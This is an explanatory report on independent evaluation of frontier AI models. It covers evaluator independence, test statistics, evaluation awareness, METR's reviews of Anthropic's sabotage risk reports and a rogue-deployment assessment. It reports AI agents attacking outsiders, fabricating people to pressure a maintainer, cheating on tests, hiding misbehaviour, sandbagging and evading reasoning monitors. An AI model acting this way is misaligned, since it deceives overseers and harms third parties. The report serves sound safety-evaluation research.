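1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and do not pay them according to their findings, and the evaluators keep full editorial control.
2. Companies admit several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them say where they disagree.
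3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to make redactions, and may make them only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such a conclusion.
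5. Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The fourth condition comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, because secure funding serves much the same purpose as a central pool. The second could provide a weak re-check. But the letter lets the developer choose the evaluator, and Gujarat's plants used that choice to their advantage. A company could meet every condition and still invite only the evaluators it expected to be lenient. Some current arrangements would not meet even these conditions. OpenAI's limits on whom Apollo may talk to don't fit the fifth, and Accenture, a very large consulting firm, would fail the first if it did other significant business with Anthropic.

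The letter's signatories want conditions like these written into standards and enforced. They give the example of AEF-1, which defines terms for outside evaluations. METR contributed to it, and the letter names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Evaluators can give such a standard some force by refusing work that doesn't meet it. Because there are few evaluators, a developer would find a joint refusal hard to ignore, unless it could find a consulting firm with lower standards.

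Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would stop developers from choosing their own assessors. Each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and select and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

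The proposed fund reproduces two important features of the Gujarat trial, and the sums are large enough to matter to organisations the size of METR. The main doubt is who would have power over it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, but the forum's members are the companies the assessors would examine. A company that disliked a report could reduce its contribution, although no single evaluator would bear the loss. It could also refuse to admit the assessor. Plants in Gujarat could not refuse, because the regulator had told them in writing which rules applied to them. A voluntary fund could therefore pay for independent reviewers but leave them without access to the companies.

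Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British financial regulators can require a bank or insurer to admit a "skilled person" and pay for their report on a subject the regulator chooses. The regulator either appoints the reviewer or approves the firm's nominee. The firm still pays, but it can't shop around for a favourable report as Gujarat's plants did, at least when the regulator makes the appointment. If banks nominate their own reviewers, an accountancy firm has some reason to stay on good terms with them so that they nominate it again.

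In skilled-person reviews the regulator sets the questions, which also addresses a bias that the Gujarat trial did not. Such reviews of AI would need a regulator with legal powers and enough expertise to ask good questions. The European Commission's power to appoint evaluators under the AI Act is fairly similar to this model.

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance to licensed verifiers whom developers choose and pay. An insurer that accepts a weak safety case has to pay from its own capital if the model does damage. This resembles accuracy pay in Gujarat, with much larger sums at stake. Because the insurance would be compulsory, a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally operate.

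Like the private regulators in Hadfield's scheme, insurers would learn most from harms that happen often. They also have little reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times their capital or a hundred times, because an insurer can lose no more than it owns. Koivula and Tlaie, who favour lower premiums for companies that accept credible assessments, concede that this is difficult because AI risks are global and systemic. Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks at all, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude these risks.

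None of these proposals clearly provides for routine, unannounced re-checks, although the other parts of the Gujarat package might have achieved little without them. Brundage and colleagues come closer by suggesting a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after Enron to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Repeating even a few reviews a year might change evaluators' behaviour if they didn't know which reviews would be repeated.

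### Can anyone qualified be independent?

Very few people can assess a frontier model properly, and nearly all of them have worked for a developer, been paid by one, relied on one for access or considered a job at one. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation ecosystem is "not robust enough right now". A strict ban on ties to developers might therefore leave only reviewers who couldn't recognise a serious problem. Long cooling-off periods create a similar problem, because someone who spends two years away from frontier models will miss several generations of them.

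In the Gujarat trial, the same audit firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the companies they audited assigned them, paid them and checked their work. Reform can therefore change the terms on which existing experts work, without waiting for a supply of experts who have no ties. But the ties in Gujarat were mainly commercial. Assigning evaluators at random will not remove a former employee's friendships at the company, or stop someone who has warned about AI for years from expecting bad results.

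It therefore makes sense to treat ties according to how easily they can be ended. An evaluator can sell shares, or stand aside if the company's rules prevent a sale. A contract can expire before a review begins. Past employment can't be undone, but evaluators can disclose it in the report, and a team can include people from other backgrounds. Brundage and colleagues also suggest consortia and subcontracting, so that a small organisation without ties could lead a review and bring in specialists with ties to work on particular questions. The lead organisation would still need enough knowledge to notice if a specialist was too lenient towards a former employer.

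### Competence

Gujarat's auditors had the degrees and certificates the state required, but many of them still filed false readings. Reviews can also fail because of technical mistakes rather than conflicts of interest. In 2026, misconfigured tests involving Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models for AI developers, let models reach the systems of real companies. The rules about fees, shares or future jobs would not have prevented this. Anyone testing a model for a dangerous ability has to be able to keep the model inside the test environment, and the developer that supplies the model has to check that they can.

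Incompetence can make a report understate or overstate a model's risks. An inexperienced evaluator may give up too early and conclude that a model lacks an ability it has, or mistake a fault in the test for alarming behaviour. The developer will probably notice a false alarm and complain, but it has much less reason to look for a missed ability.

Good testing is also expensive. Canal, an evaluator, told Axios that to test models responsibly on serious, unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one frontier company dismissed this concern and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but it would mean testing a hacking model on other people's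 systems.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice for third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Such guidance helps careful evaluators but doesn't help a developer or regulator identify them. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. These endorsements would at least reflect differences in expertise, since a group that can judge a model's knowledge of biology may not know how to contain a hacking test. They also want companies, donors and insurers to fund public checks on the quality of audits.

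## What testing a model can and cannot show

Even a competent evaluator with no conflict of interest can read too much into a test. If a model breaks into a test network once, it has the ability to do so, but a hundred failures show only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and time it was given. It may still succeed when someone tries a better method.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the network in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded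 in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The two Astra models clearly have an ability that AISI did not expect so soon. But passing a test shows only the abilities that the test required. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had to recover the scrambled copy of an administrator's password, and a faulty setting let them reach protected internal systems without breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' defences, which did not work well in the simulation, and there were no security staff to respond. So the models can take over a hardened network from a position inside it. AISI would need another test to find out whether they could get in from outside while security staff were watching for them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive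 Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned that the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. They rewrite prompts, give the model better tools, allow it more attempts and, if the developer agrees, switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. Performance also depends a good deal on the scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands and keeps track of a long task. The scaffold accounted for the difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

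A model's score also depends on how much computing it can use. In an earlier AISI test, each attempt at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones had a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Success rates were still rising at that limit, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score.

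Evaluators also need time to find out what works. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five working days before its release but got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. A low score after four days is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than the same score after 20.

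AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum estimate of the models' capability. A better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent might have improved the results.

A model could also deliberately underperform on a test. AISI found in an earlier report that models could sometimes do this when prompted to, but it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. OpenAI's researchers later instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and it was able to underperform on evaluations without being detected, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that models are incapable of faking a low score, though these experiments don't show that any model has done so without instructions.

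Some faults raise scores instead. The model may have seen the answers during training or found them in the test files, or a set-up error may have given it a head start, as in Zero Energy. An evaluator has to rule out such faults before claiming that the model's real ability is at least as high as its score.

### When a behaviour never appears

Many tests look for something the evaluator hopes not to find, such as a model tampering with its own monitoring. Suppose a model does this in a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no tampering in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so

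(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A record of 300 runs without tampering leaves room for a rate of up to 1%, because a model with a higher rate would have produced at least one case in more than 95% of such test series. The record doesn't show that the rate is probably that high. If customers used the model a million times, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases.

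Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and three million about $500 million. Short tests cost far less, but a model has more opportunities for serious sabotage in long tasks.

With few runs, it is better to solve the equation exactly. After twelve straight failures, the exact upper limit on the success rate is 22% at 95% confidence, while the shortcut gives 25%. The same calculation works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

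The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the use the evaluator cares about. Running one prompt 300 times may reveal a lot about that prompt, but it tests only one situation. A model that tampers only when it has a deadline and access to its own logs could pass all 300 runs if no run included both.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

When a behaviour does appear, the evaluator can estimate how common it is. AISI got such a result by accident in July 2026, during 122 runs of seven models meant to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which an agent used the open internet to act against real people or organisations without authorisation. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer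 refused.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. These figures do not show that AI agents in general attack outsiders in about one run out of 12.

The 8% combines models with very different records. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none.

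| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% (from 3/*n*) |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formulas treat each run as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens another agent had left behind. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent cases would be.

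The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking activity and are left on for customers. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. OpenAI noted that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet, which AISI had provided for downloading tools.

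A model might behave differently in an office, with its filters on and a task it can finish. But the test conditions do not explain everything, since some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. In the July runs, one agent tried to deceive a maintainer without anyone having suggested it. That single case is enough to prove that this can happen, but the runs are poor evidence of how often it does.

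### Models that recognise a test

AISI still doesn't know how far the agents in July believed they were in a fictional exercise. Evaluation awareness makes it harder to apply any test result to ordinary use, and it appears to be growing. The usual measure is the share of test runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. During one OpenAI training run, reported in 2025, this share rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, because it can do so without mentioning it in its reasoning.

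In June 2026 METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. According to NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that evaluators were losing the ability to test models while the models believed nobody was watching.

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for because its effect varies. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes the result too reassuring. It may also behave worse because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's behaviour in a simulation, good or bad, would be the same with real people.

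More realistic tests help to some extent. AISI tested three Anthropic models in simulated settings to see whether they would misbehave if they had the chance. It designed the simulation to be more realistic than Petri, a standard tool for such tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two, it judged AISI's version less test-like 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Models may still recognise the more realistic version as a test, however. AISI found no sabotage of research, but how reassuring that is depends on whether the models took the simulation for real work, which is very hard to establish.

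A fall in the number of recorded incidents can mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR's evaluation of Sol raises this problem. Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed and told METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR might be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might simply have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish better behaviour from better concealment, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

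Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic. He told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings, but he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for any goal much beyond the task itself. That claim is narrower than "the model is safe", and results from many different tests can support claims of this kind.

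### Long tasks and cheating

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how well AI systems work on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, so it is not a length the model can handle reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

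To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This narrowed the ranges of its estimates for recent models, but the models kept improving. By May, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. If a model solves most of the longest tasks available, METR can't tell from the results where its success rate would start to fall.

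Cheating makes the measurement less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

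| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for finding faults in the test. Excluding the attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the range then extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

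All three also depend on catching the cheating. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If METR's checks also miss some, its standard method counts them as honest successes, which inflates the 11.3-hour figure.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on the developer's own data, and a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model departs from it.

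### Results that go out of date

Test results apply to the version of the model that the evaluator tested. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on The Last Ones, and the later one succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. That difference is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models with success rates of around 45% would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time if each made only 10 attempts. But the later checkpoint also took over Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

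The version on sale may also be safer than the one tested. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and that customers get the model with stricter safeguards against giving risky cybersecurity help. The AISI result is still useful to OpenAI because it shows what those safeguards have to block.

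Evaluators can't repeat every test for each small update, so METR decides in advance which later models a result can cover. After testing GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and acting on their own. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed, METR checked whether it was an incremental development. It found no important change in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to act on, and it measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend. This approach saves a lot of work, but outsiders can't see a model's architecture or training, so it depends on the developer reporting changes accurately.

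A test can also become unsuitable as models become more capable. For years, AISI gave agents internet access when testing weaker models, and it considered the risk acceptable. It admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough before July. It ran Zero Energy without internet access.

### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol

A comparison of two models can be sound even if neither model's rate would be the same in the real world. In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulation in which agents could attack software projects without touching live systems. GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

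The models faced the same kind of simulation, so an unrealistic detail in it would probably have affected all of them. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest equal number of runs that produces both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with so few runs, two models with the same true rate would differ this much less than 1% of the time. AISI therefore has good evidence that Astra carried out such attacks more often than Sol in this simulation.

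The reason for the difference is less clear. Completing an attack takes skill as well as a willingness to break the rules, and Astra is better at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra beat Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges in FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware, although neither model solved any in the top category. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged more often in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity.

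The set-up may also have affected the results. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra proposed the unauthorised attack after AISI had given it a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for unusual routes. AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that the models may have known they were in a simulation. This could distort the comparison if Astra noticed more often than Sol.

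Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to clearly limit the test to the local systems on its list, Astra sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target, Help Net Security reported. Unclear instructions therefore do not fully explain the attacks.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. In one of them, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as significantly less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. The gap was much smaller in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, where the most serious misbehaviour was about half as common in Astra as in Sol.

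These findings are compatible, since a model can behave well in situations similar to those in its training and badly in others. Each organisation has shown how the models compare in the situations it tested, but a regulator who saw only OpenAI's results would have thought Astra more obedient in general, and one who saw only AISI's would have thought it less obedient.

### How far better methods help

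Defenders of testing can reply that most of these problems can be partly fixed. Better elicitation brings a score closer to a model's real ability, but the evaluator can't know how much ability is still hidden. One useful sign is whether extra effort still improves the results, as it did in The Last Ones right up to the limit of the budget. If success had levelled off at a tenth of the budget, AISI could have been more confident that it knew roughly what the model could do with that scaffold, though a better scaffold might still have changed that estimate.

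More runs reduce statistical uncertainty. Four times as many runs roughly halve the range around an observed rate and, if a behaviour still never appears, cut the upper bound to a quarter. AISI has published a tool called optstop that gets more from the same budget by continuing to test where an estimate is uncertain and stopping where it is precise enough. But more runs cannot show how a model behaves in a situation that nobody thought to test. AISI found that past incidents were a valuable source of test scenarios, and expects to expand this work. It also says that evaluators have to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open problem.

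Access to a model's internals could help with the problems that repeating tests can't fix. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares testing a model only through its answers to doing biology without a microscope. It describes methods for reading the activity inside a model and for changing it while the model works. For example, an evaluator might find the internal pattern that accompanies recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic has used such methods to follow up cases where a model left out information during alignment tests. OpenAI found that Astra could, when told to, evade the monitors that read its reasoning, and then also called for auditing techniques that do not rely on that reasoning.

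Tlaie and Farrell make a good case that internal access would reveal problems that other tests miss, but they do not measure how many. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in a set of models and comparing how many faults two groups of evaluators find, one with internal access and one without. The difference would show how much internal access helps, at least for the kinds of faults the researchers thought to plant.

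## Checking a developer's own argument that its risk is low

A test may show that a model failed to take over a simulated network, or that it never tampered with its monitors in 300 runs. The developer still has to argue that results like these show the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An outside reviewer of the developer's risk report checks whether the evidence is sufficient, the reasoning is sound and the conclusion is justified.

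In October 2025, Anthropic published an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), about its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. The report found a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of its successor or running itself without permission. It also claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

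### METR's procedure

Before publishing its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic asked METR to review it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how the review worked.

1. In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft, its planned redactions and a critique by its own stress-testing team. METR could question staff in a shared chat channel.
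2. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on, and asked the company whether it could confirm each one. For example, METR wanted to assume that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that the company knew nothing else about the model that researchers would consider essential.
3. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers. It also arranged private interviews with staff who had not seen them, to find out whether their accounts matched.
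4. METR asked for more detail on points that mattered to its assessment, such as how Anthropic knew that its monitors were accurate.
5. For each major claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would probably change the report's main conclusion.
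6. Anthropic revised the report, METR revised its review, and Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication.

METR had used a similar checklist when it tested GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

METR grades the reasoning separately from the conclusion because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. METR can therefore agree that a risk is low while rejecting some of the developer's reasons for thinking so.

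Some of the evidence is confidential, and METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on it. METR also assesses how much the developer redacted, whether the stated reasons are fair, whether the public's interest in the information outweighs the company's, and whether the hidden material affects any of METR's disagreements. In the pilot, it found the redactions justified. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had withheld.

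METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, also uses the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence" for objections that METR withdrew because of something Anthropic had told it privately. For instance, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and it dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers learn that METR accepted the explanation, but they can't judge it themselves.

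METR also records when private information made an objection less serious. It had a significant objection to the lack of detail on whether Opus 4.6's training tasks rewarded seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks. The scan had failed on 4% of them, but people who did a basic check of those found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then reduced the objection to minor.

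### The pilot review of Opus 4 and 4.1

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from these models was low. Anthropic had argued that a model would need to write out its reasoning to find an effective way to hide its motives, and that monitors would then probably see some sign of it. METR's main doubt was that this might be true only of complicated plans. A model could learn in training to conceal a bad goal by habit, much as a person can avoid an awkward subject without deciding to. It might learn to recognise tests in the same way, so METR thought Anthropic had trusted its alignment tests too much.

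If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down but keep the intentions. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that there had been negligible pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The review thus corrected a factual mistake about training that Anthropic's staff had missed. The mistake concerned one of the three claims on which the argument rested.

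METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. Poisoning training data, for example, might take elaborate planning at a company with good precautions but very little at a company with none.

An earlier version of METR's review contained six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version has three significant and nine minor objections, some of them new. METR accepted the conclusion despite the remaining objections because of its experience with previous models and because Opus 4 had limited abilities. The second reason weakens as models become more capable.

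### The review of Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was more critical of the argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its alignment assessment, but METR was "uncertain" about this. METR expected the model to recognise many of the simulated scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not investigated in depth how often that happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so it might have missed other things too.

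METR's other major objection was to the evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which, by its account, none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of the 16 had originally said that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five before it reported the result. METR pointed out that this might have pressured them to change their answers, since Anthropic had singled out the people whose answers implied more risk. Even without such pressure, a survey of 16 employees is weak evidence of what a model can't do.

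Anthropic privately told METR about methodological problems in its test of whether the model could carry out a hidden side task, and said the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or to start using it internally, doesn't have that evidence yet. METR's agreement therefore supports the original decision to release Opus 4.6 less than it might seem to.

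Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and listed the differences, so readers can see which faults Anthropic corrected only after an outsider had noticed them. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it allowed METR to say throughout that a review was under way, so readers could at least have noticed if no review was published.

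In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted another conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found the risk report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It also noted that one of the five employees never directly answered Anthropic's survey question, so only the other 15 participants put the chance below 50%.

### A risk assessment of four companies

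METR also wrote its own risk assessment. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November announced a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals, whereas earlier evaluations had focused on single models. The first result was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning traces. Each also supplied confidential information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

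METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

- On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, if it was cheap to check whether the work was right. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. METR used benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents.
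- On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on actual incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately.
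- On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors that read the reasoning were likely to work.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

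METR's conclusion that agents could not have kept a rogue deployment going is more reassuring than a test that found no problems in one model, because METR also looked at the safeguards and at internal use. But the conclusion assumes that the company would investigate, and METR did not claim that a company would necessarily notice a small rogue deployment.

METR disclosed that a company could leave at any point before approving the use of its confidential information, and that METR would not have announced the departure. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.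 It attributed several of these choices to its need for good working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions it describes would probably not reverse them. But the omissions make the report less useful to anyone who wants to know which company is the most careful.

### Why a sound-looking argument leaves some doubt

An argument may contain a mistake that neither its authors nor its reviewers have noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when an argument concludes that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then

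P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The argument gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the argument is sound (A). To get the actual probability, P(X), one also has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but it has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the argument.

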